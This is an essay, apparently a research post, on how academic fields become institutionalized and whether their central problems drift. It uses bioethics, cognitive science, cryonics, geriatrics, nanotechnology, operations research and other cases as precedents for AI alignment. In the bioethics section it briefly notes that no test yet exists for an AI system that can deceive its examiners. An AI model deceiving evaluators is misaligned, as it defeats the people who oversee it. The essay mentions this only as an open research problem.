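In a project linked to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten academic fields that set out to develop a technology. They included AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries and lab-grown meat, as well as genetic circuits and DNA nanotechnology, which build devices out of genes or DNA. The last two fields are more speculative: atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble objects atom by atom, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), which aims to undo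 the damage of aging.

To find out when each field became self-sustaining, Snodin and Kinniment listed 29 factors that might help a field grow and recorded which were present each year, mostly from 1920 to 2020. The factors include a prestigious advocate, a prototype that does at least part of what the finished technology would do, and at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accept a real chance of failure. They dated each field's origin to the year someone first deliberately worked on the technology.

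Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. The times were 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, with genetic circuits the fastest and lab-grown meat the slowest. Atomically precise manufacturing and SENS had not become self-sustaining, one after 31 years and the other after 40.

The median covers only the successes. Snodin also used a statistical method that accounts for the years the other two fields had already spent trying, and got an average of 31 years, compared with 23.5 for the eight successes alone. The 31-year average may still be too low, because the method in effect assumes that both remaining fields will succeed by year 63, as lab-grown meat did.

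Fields with fewer than 13 of the 29 factors rarely became self-sustaining in the following year, while those with more than 20 had a good chance of doing so. In the two decades before a field succeeded, it usually gained funding that tolerated failure, a network of researchers, a prominent paper, working prototypes and some powerful people who wanted the technology. Most of the eight fields had no prestigious advocate when they became self-sustaining. The support of Hinton and Bengio therefore seems less decisive for alignment than Frickel and Gross's theory suggests, although Snodin suspects that such advocates are simply hard to get.

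Funding alone did not make a field succeed. All eight successful fields had risk-tolerant funding before they became self-sustaining, sometimes for more than ten years. The two unsuccessful fields also had such funding, but they had no prototypes and mainstream scientists opposed them. All eight successes had prototypes and faced no such opposition in the year they became self-sustaining.

This comparison rests on two cases. Snodin and Kinniment had trouble finding more because fields that made some progress and then faded leave few records. They probably heard of these two through communities interested in futuristic technology, which may hear mostly about very ambitious ideas that other scientists reject.

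Their judgments are another source of error. They spent about 10 to 20 hours on most fields, relying largely on Wikipedia and web searches. The same person recorded a field's factors and decided when it had become self-sustaining, and may have been drawn to a year when several factors appeared at once. Snodin checked for this and found that the factor count matched the chosen years suspiciously well compared with the years just before and after. But the link between factor counts and success survived when Snodin dropped three fields at random or shifted the chosen years by a few years.

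A field can also become self-sustaining without becoming a discipline. Snodin and Kinniment judged that quantum computing became self-sustaining in 1996, two years after the mathematician Peter Shor discovered an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break common codes. Thirty years later, most of its researchers still work in departments of physics, computer science or engineering. The times in this study are therefore closer to a minimum for how long a discipline takes to form.

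### When alignment's clock started

At the median of 18 years, alignment would have become self-sustaining in 2018 if it began with Yudkowsky's institute in 2000, or would do so in 2032 if it began in 2014, when Bostrom's book brought the problem to a wide public. That 14-year difference is larger than the 10-year spread among six of the eight successful fields, which took between 16 and 26 years.

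The choice also affects how established alignment looks today. Snodin and Kinniment expect a self-sustaining field to have steady funding from varied sources, many research groups applying for that funding, and agreement on its main problems. Many groups applied to the Alignment Project, so alignment clearly meets the second condition. But its independent funding still comes mostly from a few donors, and its researchers disagree about which problems are central, so it probably doesn't qualify yet.

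A field that began in 2000 and isn't yet self-sustaining is late, because seven of the ten fields were self-sustaining by the age of 26. The other three were lab-grown meat and the two that never succeeded. A field that began in 2014 is 12 years old, and only genetic circuits had succeeded by that age.

One reader of the study suspected that lab-grown meat looked slow only because it was timed from when someone first proposed the idea. Snodin replied that the timing starts when someone begins work, and that Willem van Eelen began working on lab-grown meat in the 1950s. By that rule, alignment started in the early 2000s, when Yudkowsky's institute turned to the dangers of AI. Hardly anyone else was working on alignment then, but the same was true of lab-grown meat in the 1950s.

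Alignment also fits the study poorly because it has no agreed end point. Snodin and Kinniment chose technologies with a clear one, such as a fusion plant that produces power. Researchers don't agree on what would count as solving alignment, or even as a prototype. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes present models more useful and better behaved, which could count as part of what the finished technology is meant to do. Soares would say that it lacks the part that matters, because he doubts that such behavior would survive the "sharp left turn" he expects. Having a prototype was one of the two things that separated success from failure in the study, so its lesson for alignment depends on whether this method counts as one.

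The study is also most relevant to technologies that companies won't fund until academics have done a lot of work, whereas AI companies already fund alignment research. Another reader pointed out that a field could take large sums from several companies trying to influence its results and still count as self-sustaining. Whitley's theory also gives reason to worry about who controls a field's standards.

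### Bioethics and the doctors who left it open

Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then new treatments such as heart transplants raised ethical questions, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to study the disease. Most doctors regarded these questions as a distraction from medicine, but theologians, philosophers and lawyers began to study them full-time and to call themselves bioethicists.

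Muehlhauser draws heavily on a 2013 history by Baker, who argues that the American Medical Association (AMA) created the opening for bioethicists. From 1903 to the 1970s, the AMA let each doctor decide how to interpret its ethical principles. The profession therefore had little to offer legislators and judges who wanted authoritative advice, and they turned to bioethicists.

European doctors faced the same new treatments but kept control of the subject. The Dutch medical association negotiated the country's euthanasia rules with the legal authorities and gave bioethicists no major role. Britain's National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients, with little public argument from bioethicists. The comparison supports Baker's explanation, but American foundations were also funding bioethics at the time, so the difference may not be due to the doctors alone.

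The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969 and soon published the leading bioethics journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Coefficient Giving committed about that much to AI safety every two weeks in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

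Medical schools were quick to require ethics courses. In 1972, 94 of 102 American schools answered a survey, and none of them required a course in medical ethics. About a third offered an optional course, and 15 taught no medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics in the first two years. In a 2008 survey, all 59 schools required one.

Publishers had seen no market for medical ethics textbooks because no school had required the subject. When schools began to need one, their teachers found *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by two bioethicists. Generations of medical students therefore learned to discuss ethics in the bioethicists' terms, such as autonomy and justice, rather than the AMA's.

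Hospitals followed a similar course. In 1983 only 4.3 percent of the larger hospitals in a national survey had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting up these committees, and by 1985 the share had reached 60 percent. Three years later the body that accredits American hospitals began requiring a committee or its equivalent.

Bioethics went from its first major center to required courses in most medical schools in about 15 years. A required course does not make a subject a discipline, because a school can hire a philosopher or a doctor to teach it, but it gives the school a lasting reason to employ someone who knows the subject. Muehlhauser warns that this account is simplified and might be substantially wrong. If it is right, money helped, but the deciding factor was that courts, hospitals and medical schools needed experts whom the established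 profession had not supplied.

### Cognitive science and its four doctoral departments

Cognitive science studies the mind and other intelligent systems by combining psychology, AI, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. According to the history *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?*, the people who created it in the 1950s did not at first try to found a discipline, and each group kept its posts in its original field. Most of the early money came from private foundations. In 1960 the Carnegie Foundation gave Harvard an unrestricted grant for a Center for Cognitive Studies.

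By the end of the 1970s, cognitive science had much of what alignment has now. Four researchers with backgrounds in AI and psychology founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977, and three of them set up the Cognitive Science Society two years later. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation made large grants to several universities for research centers. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993), a report on a workshop for the National Science Foundation, found more than 40 undergraduate programs in the United States.

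Only a few universities, including Brown, MIT and the University of California, San Diego, had departments of cognitive science. Most programs were shared by several departments, and Stillings describes why it was hard to give them a department of their own. Existing departments feared losing students, money, space and new posts. Professors who wanted to start a program worried that it would hurt their chances of tenure. Organizers of programs without a department often had to renegotiate their budget and teaching, and struggled to get new posts. Many of these programs also depended on courses that other departments had designed for their own students.

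A quarter of a century later, in *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) used four measures to try to assess whether the field had become a coherent whole. Rigoli, Goel and colleagues (2020) also describe these measures in *Where is Cognitive Science Now?*

- **Authors:** most contributors to *Cognitive Science* worked in psychology.
- **Citations:** the journals around it in citation networks were increasingly psychology journals.
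- **Professors:** only four departments of cognitive science awarded PhDs, and psychologists were overrepresented among their faculty.
- **Teaching:** 33 North American institutions offered a bachelor's degree in the subject in 2018, and no single course was compulsory at all of them.

Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had failed to become a mature interdisciplinary field and that psychology had largely absorbed it. The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published 11 commentaries on their paper, many of them critical.

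Gentner (2019) argues in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* that the founders of cognitive science never wanted a single theory. Gentner asked two of them, Don Norman and Allan Collins, about this. Norman replied that no discipline has one coherent view, and gave physics, chemistry and biology as examples. Collins hadn't thought about the question, and had just wanted a journal where people in AI, psychology and linguistics could compare ideas. Gentner thinks this variety of views let the field take in new approaches, such as neural networks, that it would otherwise have missed.

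Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, thinks it is too early to declare the end of cognitive science. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, argue that Núñez et al.'s criteria do not suit the field, which they consider thriving. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, found more variety in the society's second journal, where 13 of the 42 special topics published in its first ten years drew on anthropology.

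The objections are stronger on research than on jobs. Bender accepts the findings about professors and courses and thinks they should worry anyone committed to the field. Gentner agrees that psychology has become too dominant, citing its share of submissions to *Cognitive Science*, which was about 71 percent from 2015 to 2019. The share from AI and computer science had fallen from 25 to 12 percent since the early 2000s.

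A science can do well without a single theory, but an academic job market needs graduates whose training other universities recognize. The closing paragraphs of the 2019 study, reproduced in New Savanna's *What happened to cognitive science?* (2024), raise the question of what an employer should expect a cognitive science graduate to know. That is hard to answer if the degrees have no course in common. Cognitive science departments also have little reason to prefer cognitive science graduates to psychologists who work on the same topics.

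Few universities created departments of cognitive science, mainly because psychology, an established neighboring field with many more posts, could take over the subject. Psychology also changed as a result. Gentner points out that psychologists can now propose theories of internal mental structures and build computer models of them, which behaviorism, the school that dominated American psychology before the 1950s, had discouraged. The founders' ideas therefore spread widely even without many departments of their own.

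### Cryonics and its neighbors

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by 2015 companies had preserved only about 250 people. The practice has never become part of normal medicine or a recognized academic subject.

Muehlhauser thinks supporters of cryonics may have made things worse by seeking public attention before they had done much scientific work. The publicity annoyed cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living tissue, and some of them wrongly believed it had brought cryonics a lot of money. Supporters were also often dismissive of established scientists, whom they most needed as recruits and allies.

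According to a history by Mike Darwin, a cryonicist, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists' professional society changed its bylaws to keep cryonicists out. Cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Cryobiologists also urged the California board that regulated funeral directors to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down. Muehlhauser warns that Darwin may be biased.

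Cryonics might have failed even with more tactful supporters, because nobody has shown that a frozen person can be revived. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether the hostility made a difference. He found a similar pattern in molecular nanotechnology, but the study of ten technologies includes essentially the same proposal under the name "atomically precise manufacturing", so the two studies are not independent evidence about scientific opposition.

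Lack of results is the most likely reason cryonics didn't win a place in universities. Hostile researchers in neighboring fields can block memberships and promotions, but they would have found it much harder to dismiss cryonics if it had revived a frozen animal. Fusion researchers have been unable to build a practical power plant for decades, but they kept their standing because their early machines did produce fusion reactions.

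### Geriatrics and the missing recruits

By the early 1980s geriatrics, the medical care of older people, had journals, textbooks and professional societies in the United States, but few doctors specialized in it. The John A. Hartford Foundation concentrated almost entirely on building up the field. It paid for research centers, doctoral students, courses and training for doctors, nurses and social workers. It also worked with its grantees to get questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams, to give schools a reason to teach the subject. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million.

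In 2017, Muehlhauser judged that the strategy had basically worked and that the field would have grown much more slowly without it. But the number of board-certified geriatricians in the United States fell 28 percent, from 10,270 in 2000 to 7,413 in 2022. The population aged 65 and over grew by more than 60 percent over the same two decades, according to KFF Health News' *Who Will Care for Older Adults?* In 2022–23, 30 percent of the 411 training fellowships went unfilled.

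Part of the fall occurred because many of the first doctors to qualify have retired and others have not renewed their certificates, which last ten years, as the geriatrician Jerry Gurwitz points out in BioEdge's *The number of elderly is rising* (2025). But a healthy field would have trained enough new doctors to replace them.

Lower pay and low prestige discourage doctors from entering geriatrics. Geriatricians must complete an extra year of training, but their median salary trails general internists' pay by 9 percent and the pay of hospitalists, who treat patients only in hospital, by 14 percent, according to *Why physicians don't want to specialize in geriatrics* (Becker's Physician Leadership). Geriatricians told KFF Health News that many of their colleagues see older patients as unappealing or not worth the effort.

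Medical schools must teach bioethics but not geriatrics, and fewer than half require any practical training in geriatrics. The Hartford Foundation had far more money than the early bioethicists' funders, but it could not make geriatrics compulsory in most schools.

Geriatricians have had more success in changing how other doctors work. More than 3,400 hospitals, nursing homes and clinics have joined a program to make their care suit older patients, and more than 400 emergency departments have earned accreditation in geriatric care. Michael Harper, who chaired the board of the American Geriatrics Society, told KFF Health News that the aim is for everybody in the workforce to have some expertise in geriatrics. The specialty itself has had less success, mainly because people with the necessary training had better-paid and more prestigious alternatives.

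### How alignment compares

Before 2016, alignment looked much like cryonics. Its supporters worked mostly outside universities, and *Superintelligence* reached a wide audience before alignment researchers had produced much technical work. The supporters' message was also harder on AI researchers than anything cryonicists told cryobiologists.

AI alignment came to resemble cryonics less once its methods worked on language models, which won over many of its critics. Theorists who study ideal agents are still closer to the cryonicists' position because they have no comparable results, but other researchers mostly ignore them rather than try to drive them out.

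Geriatrics struggles to attract trainees, while alignment's mentoring programs turn away most applicants. In both fields, though, trained people can earn more by choosing a different job. A doctor who chooses general medicine leaves geriatrics, whereas a computer scientist who turns down a professorship for a job at OpenAI can still work on alignment, but the academic discipline loses a teacher.

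Geriatrics also shows how alignment methods could spread without a discipline. Geriatricians hope every doctor will learn to care for older patients. If every AI engineer similarly learned to test for misaligned behavior, the methods could spread even while the number of specialists fell, but engineers would depend on those few specialists for new methods.

Cognitive science is the closest match to alignment on academic posts. Like alignment, it drew on several fields, had private donors and founded a journal. Psychology, an established discipline with far more posts, could hire cognitive scientists, as computer science can now hire alignment researchers. Alignment may have a weaker start, since four universities set up cognitive science departments that award PhDs and none has yet done so for alignment.

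Alignment researchers share a practical goal, which cognitive scientists never did. That might make it easier to agree on a curriculum, although alignment researchers still disagree about which problems matter most. They can also stay within their subject when they join companies. Gentner notes that many AI researchers moved away from cognitive science because they now work in companies on projects that don't involve thinking about how minds work.

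Bioethics is the most hopeful precedent for alignment, but currently the one it fits least well. American doctors had left medical ethics open to outsiders, whereas the largest AI companies employ their own alignment teams and publish their own safety policies. They are more like the European medical societies, which kept their authority and left bioethicists in a secondary role. Alignment would come closer to the American case if governments decided that companies could not be trusted to judge their own models and required outside expert reviews, or if accrediting bodies made alignment compulsory in computing degrees. Universities would then need people to teach the reviewers, much as medical schools needed people to teach ethics.

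## What happened to the problems of fields that were institutionalized

Kuhn and Wentworth gave reasons to expect institutionalization to redirect a field toward different problems, and critics in several older fields think this happened to theirs. The critics' complaints need checking, because researchers sometimes have good reasons to change their problems.

### A test for redirection

The test begins by comparing the problems that a field's members considered central before they had posts and regular funding with the problems they worked on some years later. Documents from the time are the best source for the earlier problems, since disappointed founders may remember the early days too fondly. If the later problems are different and easier, the next step is to find out why.

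Researchers may have dropped a problem because hiring committees, funders or official clients did not reward work on it. The best evidence for this is a similar group that worked under different institutions and kept the problem.

Researchers may also abandon a problem because they solved it or discovered that it had no solution. In that case, some of those who abandoned it should be people who once cared about it and can name the result that changed their minds.

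Sometimes a larger group adopts the field's name for work it was already doing, while the original researchers carry on under another label. Nobody has changed topic, but to an outsider this looks just like redirection, because the grants and journals that carry the name now cover something else.

These causes can operate together. A funder may, for instance, decide which of two groups gets to use a name. For six older fields, the two lists look roughly like this:

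| Field | Central problem early on | Main work later |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Machines that build products by positioning molecules | Chemistry and materials science at very small scales |
| Operations research | Practical problems of commanders and managers | Mathematical models and methods, especially in North America |
| Bioethics | Which goals medicine and biology should serve | In government and hospitals, whether a practice satisfies agreed principles |
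| Genetic toxicology | Protecting future generations from inherited damage | Screening chemicals that might cause cancer, and studying how mutations happen |
| Law and economics | Using economics to analyze legal rules | The same |
| Conservation biology | Preventing the loss of species and habitats | The same, with disputes about whose benefit comes first |

### Nanotechnology and its name

K. Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it for a technology that did not yet exist, based on molecular assemblers, which would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. Drexler thought assemblers could build almost anything, precisely and without pollution, but warned that self-copying ones could threaten life on Earth.

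In 2000 the US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative to fund research at very small scales. According to Muehlhauser, the initiative largely excluded Drexler, and most of what people now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine that sided with Drexler, argued that lawmakers thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, not stain-free trousers. If so, Drexler's vision helped fund other people's research.

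The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University who had spent a decade calling for a national research program. In 2003 a chemistry magazine printed an exchange of letters between Smalley and Eric Drexler (Baum, 2003).

Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that none of his designs had such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole molecules and let them react, as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, so machines that relied on them could never make silicon, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology needs.

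Drexler then explained that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes. Computer-controlled conveyors would bring molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley was not satisfied, because he thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction and that very few reactions would work reliably.

Neither Drexler nor Smalley cited an experiment that settled their dispute, and Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. Smalley may well have been right, since Snodin and Kinniment found that the field still had no prototype decades later. But Smalley also feared that talk of disaster would turn the public against all nanotechnology research, so scientific doubt was not the only motive for distancing the field from Drexler's ideas.

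New knowledge does not fully explain the change, because Drexler and his supporters never gave up the original problem. Drexler began calling it "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion with everyone else's work. The main change seems to be that other researchers took over the name "nanotechnology," partly because of government funding. The two groups were not entirely separate, however. Smalley wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in the field, so Drexler's book drew in someone who later rejected its main claim.

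Drexler counted much of the newcomers' research, such as protein engineering, as progress toward his goal, but he doubted that separate projects would ever add up to a working factory unless somebody designed the whole system. The word "alignment" could change meaning in a similar way if most machine-learning researchers came to use it for making products follow instructions. Researchers worried about systems that humans can't supervise would then need another name for their work, and grants for alignment might no longer cover it.

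### Operations research and the mathematicians

Operations research began in Britain in the late 1930s. During the Second World War, scientists used it to help commanders with urgent practical questions, such as how large to make a convoy, and after the war it spread to business management. Russell Ackoff, who helped start its university programs and professional societies in the United States, later regretted the result.

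*The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979) blamed academics for damaging the field's practice. According to extracts in McGee's Musings' *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), Ackoff thought that by the mid-1960s people who had never practised operations research were teaching most American courses in it, and that journals and classrooms had filled up with imaginary problems. He argued that researchers had fitted their methods to the problem in the field's first two decades, but now looked for problems that suited their methods. Ackoff accepted part of the blame. The paper also declared that "American Operations Research is dead even though it has yet to be buried."

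Some colleagues took the charge seriously. *The Last Mohicans of OR*, a reply to another article in the same dispute, called it one of the most serious challenges the field had faced. *Changing the Future of Operations Research*, also from 1979, conjectured that the field might lose its identity and be absorbed by other fields. Corbett and Van Wassenhove (1993), in *The Natural Drift*, thought theorists and consultants had gradually moved apart, leaving few people in between to adapt methods to new practical problems.

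Others disagreed that operations research (OR) was dead. Pidd (2001) concluded in *The futures of OR* that the field had survived and, at least in Britain, had changed in some of the ways Ackoff wanted. In a column from the field's main professional society, INFORMS (2010), a character recalls that Ackoff laughed when the character asked him how much he would trust a doctor who had pronounced the same patient dead three times, at ten-year intervals.

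The field's survival doesn't settle the complaint about its problems, but a count of articles helps. *Drift or Shift?* (Denizel, Usdiken and Tuncalp, 2003) randomly sampled 300 articles from six leading journals, 100 from each of three periods. It classed an article as theoretical if it did not use real data from a real organization. Two of the researchers coded the articles and agreed on 77 percent of a trial batch of 30. The table gives the share of theoretical articles by the location of the first author's employer.

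| First author's location | 1958–1962 | 1978–1982 | 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 77% (56 of 73) | 68% (50 of 73) | 70% (37 of 53) |
| United Kingdom | 20% (3 of 15) | 25% (3 of 12) | 50% (6 of 12) |
| Other countries | 75% (9 of 12) | 87% (13 of 15) | 57% (20 of 35) |

The North American share stayed about the same or fell slightly over these 40 years. It should have risen if universities had slowly drawn American researchers away from practice. That shift had come earlier. Denizel and colleagues cite one observer who found that most papers in the 1952 volume of the journal *Operations Research* dealt with applications, and a study that found "untested theory" filled more than half of the journal by 1962.

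The British figures are small, but they suggest that the American pattern was not inevitable. British researchers had access to much the same mathematics, so new knowledge can't easily explain the difference. Operations research moved into American universities soon after the war, while in Britain it stayed longer with companies and public bodies, and experienced practitioners led its later move into universities. This contrast is the best evidence in the six cases that institutions affect which problems researchers choose.

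But being a professor can't have been the whole cause. Around 1960, among authors who worked outside universities, about 77 percent of North Americans' articles were theoretical, compared with about 16 percent of British authors' articles. Denizel and colleagues attribute the American pattern to a wider postwar effort to turn management into a science, which promised business schools more prestige. Ackoff had supported the effort. In 1962 he called for students and faculty who would devote themselves entirely to operational research, warning that the field would otherwise lose its place among the sciences.

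American operations research seems to have changed within about a decade, while its founders were still in charge. That is faster than the process Wentworth described, in which each generation of researchers slowly replaces the last. In alignment, then, the first few years of journals and posts might matter more than the gradual effect of hiring committees.

Journals also give a partial view of the field, because companies rarely publish the solutions to their own problems. American practitioners may have kept solving such problems without publishing their work. The count does show that the published research, from which students learn the field, had been mostly theoretical for about 20 years by the time Ackoff complained.

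### Bioethics and the debate about goals

The sociologist John Evans argues that as American bioethicists won authority over medical ethics, they stopped asking the most important question.

According to Evans's *A Critical History of Bioethics* (2022), the debate began in the 1960s among scientists worried about new techniques such as genetic engineering and organ transplants. Theologians soon joined in. They argued about ends, meaning the goals that such techniques should serve, for example whether medicine should try to perfect humanity or reduce inequality. A debate about means is narrower, because the participants take the goals for granted and ask only whether a technique achieves them.

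Evans thinks the debate narrowed when its audience changed. In 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee experiment, Congress created a commission to identify ethical principles for research on people. The commission's Belmont Report named three (respect for persons, doing good, and justice) and matched each to a procedure, such as informed consent for respect for persons. Bioethicists later turned these into four principles, and the committees that review research and advise hospitals adopted them. One textbook for hospital ethics advisers prints the four on a pocket card.

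Officials had good reasons to like this approach. Because they are unelected, they can't be seen to impose their own values on the public, but they can apply principles that supposedly belong to everyone. A short, fixed list also makes a decision look like a calculation that outsiders can check. Evans, in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*, describes how a government commission in the early 1980s treated the religious worry that genetic engineers were "playing God" as a worry about safety. Most theologians eventually left these official debates, which excluded arguments about goals.

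Evans's data concern human genetic engineering, one topic within bioethics. For the 2002 book *Playing God?*, he traced which authors cited one another in the literature from the late 1950s to 1995, and studied texts and interviews from a government commission and a United Methodist Church commission. An early outline of the project, *Playing God? Human Genetic Engineering and the Transformation of Bioethical Debate*, reports that besides religious language, some secular kinds of argument became marginal, including appeals to duties that hold whatever the consequences. It attributes the change to bioethics' growing reliance on the state, rather than voluntary organizations, for money and legitimacy.

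Wolpe (2003), in a *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, admires the book but objects that Evans defined his categories in a way that assumed part of his conclusion. Evans counted people as bioethicists only if they argued about means, which excluded Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom almost everyone in the field regards as founders. Wolpe says bioethicists argue about ultimate goals almost endlessly in books, journals and the press. He also doubts that a government commission in a democracy should settle such questions.

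Other reviewers found further gaps. The philosopher Juho Ritola noted in a 2003 review that ethicists were then taking up practical questions in many areas, so bioethics may have been part of a larger trend. Ritola also suspected that "playing God" lost its force because nobody could give it a clear meaning, which would be a reason to abandon the phrase regardless of the audience. Lammers (2002), in *Squelching moral debate*, pointed out that the data end in 1995, before President George W. Bush appointed a commission some of whose members did ask about purposes.

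Evans's later essays partly accept Wolpe's point. They divide bioethics into four areas, three of which serve research committees, hospitals and policymakers. In the fourth, bioethicists try to persuade the public and still debate goals. Evans places most purely academic bioethics there. So in bioethics, professors kept debating the original question, while the people who advised officials narrowed it.

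The test therefore points to institutions, though mainly to government and hospitals. The change of people also contributed, as theologians left the official debates and a new profession took them over. The outside demand that won bioethicists a lasting place also seems to have narrowed their questions. If governments required expert reviews of AI models, officials would probably want a fixed list of tests that a company can pass, but nobody yet knows how to write such a test for a system that can deceive its examiners.

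### Genetic toxicology and future generations

Chemicals that cause mutations were useful laboratory tools for geneticists after the 1940s. In the late 1960s, some geneticists began to warn that similar chemicals in food, drugs and pesticides might be damaging people's eggs and sperm, and that later generations could inherit the harm. *Chemical Consequences* (Frickel, 2004) describes how they turned this worry into a new field, based on archives and interviews with about 30 of the scientists. Frickel later helped to write the theory of scientific movements.

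The Environmental Mutagen Society, founded in 1969, grew from 87 to 452 members in a year. Most of the leaders had secure careers and campaigned through workshops, newsletters and testimony to Congress. They were careful to keep the society looking neutral, while many of them worked privately to restrict dangerous chemicals.

An early list of the field's aims makes the test easier to apply. In 1966 a group of geneticists advising the National Institutes of Health made four recommendations:

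- a registry of chemicals known to cause mutations
- a program to screen chemicals
- cheaper and more sensitive tests
- monitoring of human populations for genetic change

The campaigners achieved the first three aims within about ten years. The registry began in 1970, scientists developed about 200 kinds of test between 1971 and 1986, and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 brought mutation testing into federal requirements for new chemicals. They made little progress on the fourth aim, which was closest to the original worry. When Frickel wrote, only one test on the egg or sperm cells of mammals was used to monitor populations.

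Meanwhile, the field's attention had moved to cancer. In 1973 Bruce Ames, a biochemist at Berkeley, argued that chemicals that cause cancer also cause mutations. The Ames test exposes bacteria to a chemical and takes two or three days, while some tests on mammals took months and cost far more. Regulators and companies adopted the quick tests to screen chemicals for cancer risk. Allen (2005), reviewing Frickel's book in a medical journal, agrees that warnings about the human gene pool gradually became less frequent and cancer became the main concern.

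Institutions pushed in this direction. Cancer research had the money, and the geneticist H. J. Muller complained as early as 1950 that mutation research had become "a tail to the cancer kite." The 1976 law then created a steady market for cheap, standard tests. By the 1990s, researchers had moved on to studying exactly how mutations happen. Some of the people Frickel interviewed had never considered identifying hazards to be real science.

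New knowledge also contributed to this shift. Many chemicals that cause cancer damage DNA, although scientists at first exaggerated how well the tests could predict cancer. The original problem was also extremely hard. James Crow, a geneticist who had led the warnings, admitted that there was still no reliable way to get from a measurement of DNA damage to the welfare of people many generations later. Researchers may have neglected the problem because nobody would pay for the work or because they didn't know how to solve it, and it is hard to separate these explanations using the historical record.

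The easier work still benefited society somewhat. A test that keeps a mutation-causing chemical off the market over cancer concerns may also protect eggs and sperm, so the field probably served part of its original aim without studying it directly. Researchers who improve today's AI systems might likewise reduce some of the risk from later ones.

Genetic toxicology also never became a discipline. In 2004 it had no regular departments in American universities or medical schools and was centered in federal laboratories and agencies. So keeping alignment out of university departments would not be enough to protect its hardest problems.

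### Law and economics

Some fields kept their aims as they grew. One was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to study legal rules and started at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Steven Teles tells its history in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which Muehlhauser summarizes.

Much of the early growth was due to Henry Manne, a law professor with a talent for raising money. He ran economics courses for law professors and for federal judges, and by 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. He also started a program that paid for economics students to take law degrees. Of its 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools.

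In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative philanthropy, began funding law and economics programs at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools wanted to keep up, and eight more set up Olin programs between 1986 and 1989. From 1985 to 1989 Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field, or about $9 million in 2017 dollars. Olin remained its leading funder for more than a decade.

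Researchers in law and economics kept doing what the field's founders had set out to do. A steady donor helped, as did training judges, who could use the ideas in court. But the central problem was also unusually easy. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled winning tenure by pointing out that in bankruptcy a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. One law review accepted an article four days after he had the idea for it. In the invented example of the hiring committee, law and economics would be the tractable problem and also a valuable one, so its researchers would have had no reason to leave it.

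The donors' political aim survived less fully than the method they funded. The field leans to the right, but many of its scholars lean left or simply want law to rest on better evidence. A donor can therefore protect a method more easily than the political purpose behind the funding.

Another part of Teles's history is more relevant to hard problems. The first conservative public-interest law firms relied on local businesses, which tended to abandon their principles whenever government intervention helped their profits. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation, another conservative donor, criticizing the whole strategy. He advised the movement to depend less on business, to compete in universities, and to stop favoring activities that were easy to measure but achieved little, such as filing briefs in other people's cases. By the 1990s many foundations had moved their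 money accordingly, and the movement did much better. Funders had noticed that their grants were rewarding the wrong work and changed them, partly because they could see from court decisions when they were losing.

### Conservation biology

Conservation biology had a harder problem than law and economics, and it made its aim part of its definition. In 1985 the biologist Michael Soulé called it a "crisis discipline," in which people must act before they know all the facts, and listed the values it rested on, including that the diversity of living things is good. That year he and others founded the Society for Conservation Biology, whose journal began publication in 1987. Members have since argued fiercely about whether to protect nature for its own sake or for its benefits to people, but neither side treats the loss of species and habitats as minor.

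Stating the aim openly probably helped, because a member who ignored it would have had to explain why. The field also had a steady audience for its original question, since the Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires American agencies to decide which species need protection, and they need biologists to advise them. Conservation biologists can also count animals and measure forests, so they have some way to learn that a plan has failed.

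A field can keep an aim in its mission statement even after the aim has stopped influencing daily work. In 2008 Andrew Knight and colleagues reported that about two-thirds of the published studies proposing areas for conservation had led to no action, mainly because the researchers had never planned for any. This resembles the problem Ackoff described. Conservation biology is therefore a weaker counterexample than its stated aims suggest.

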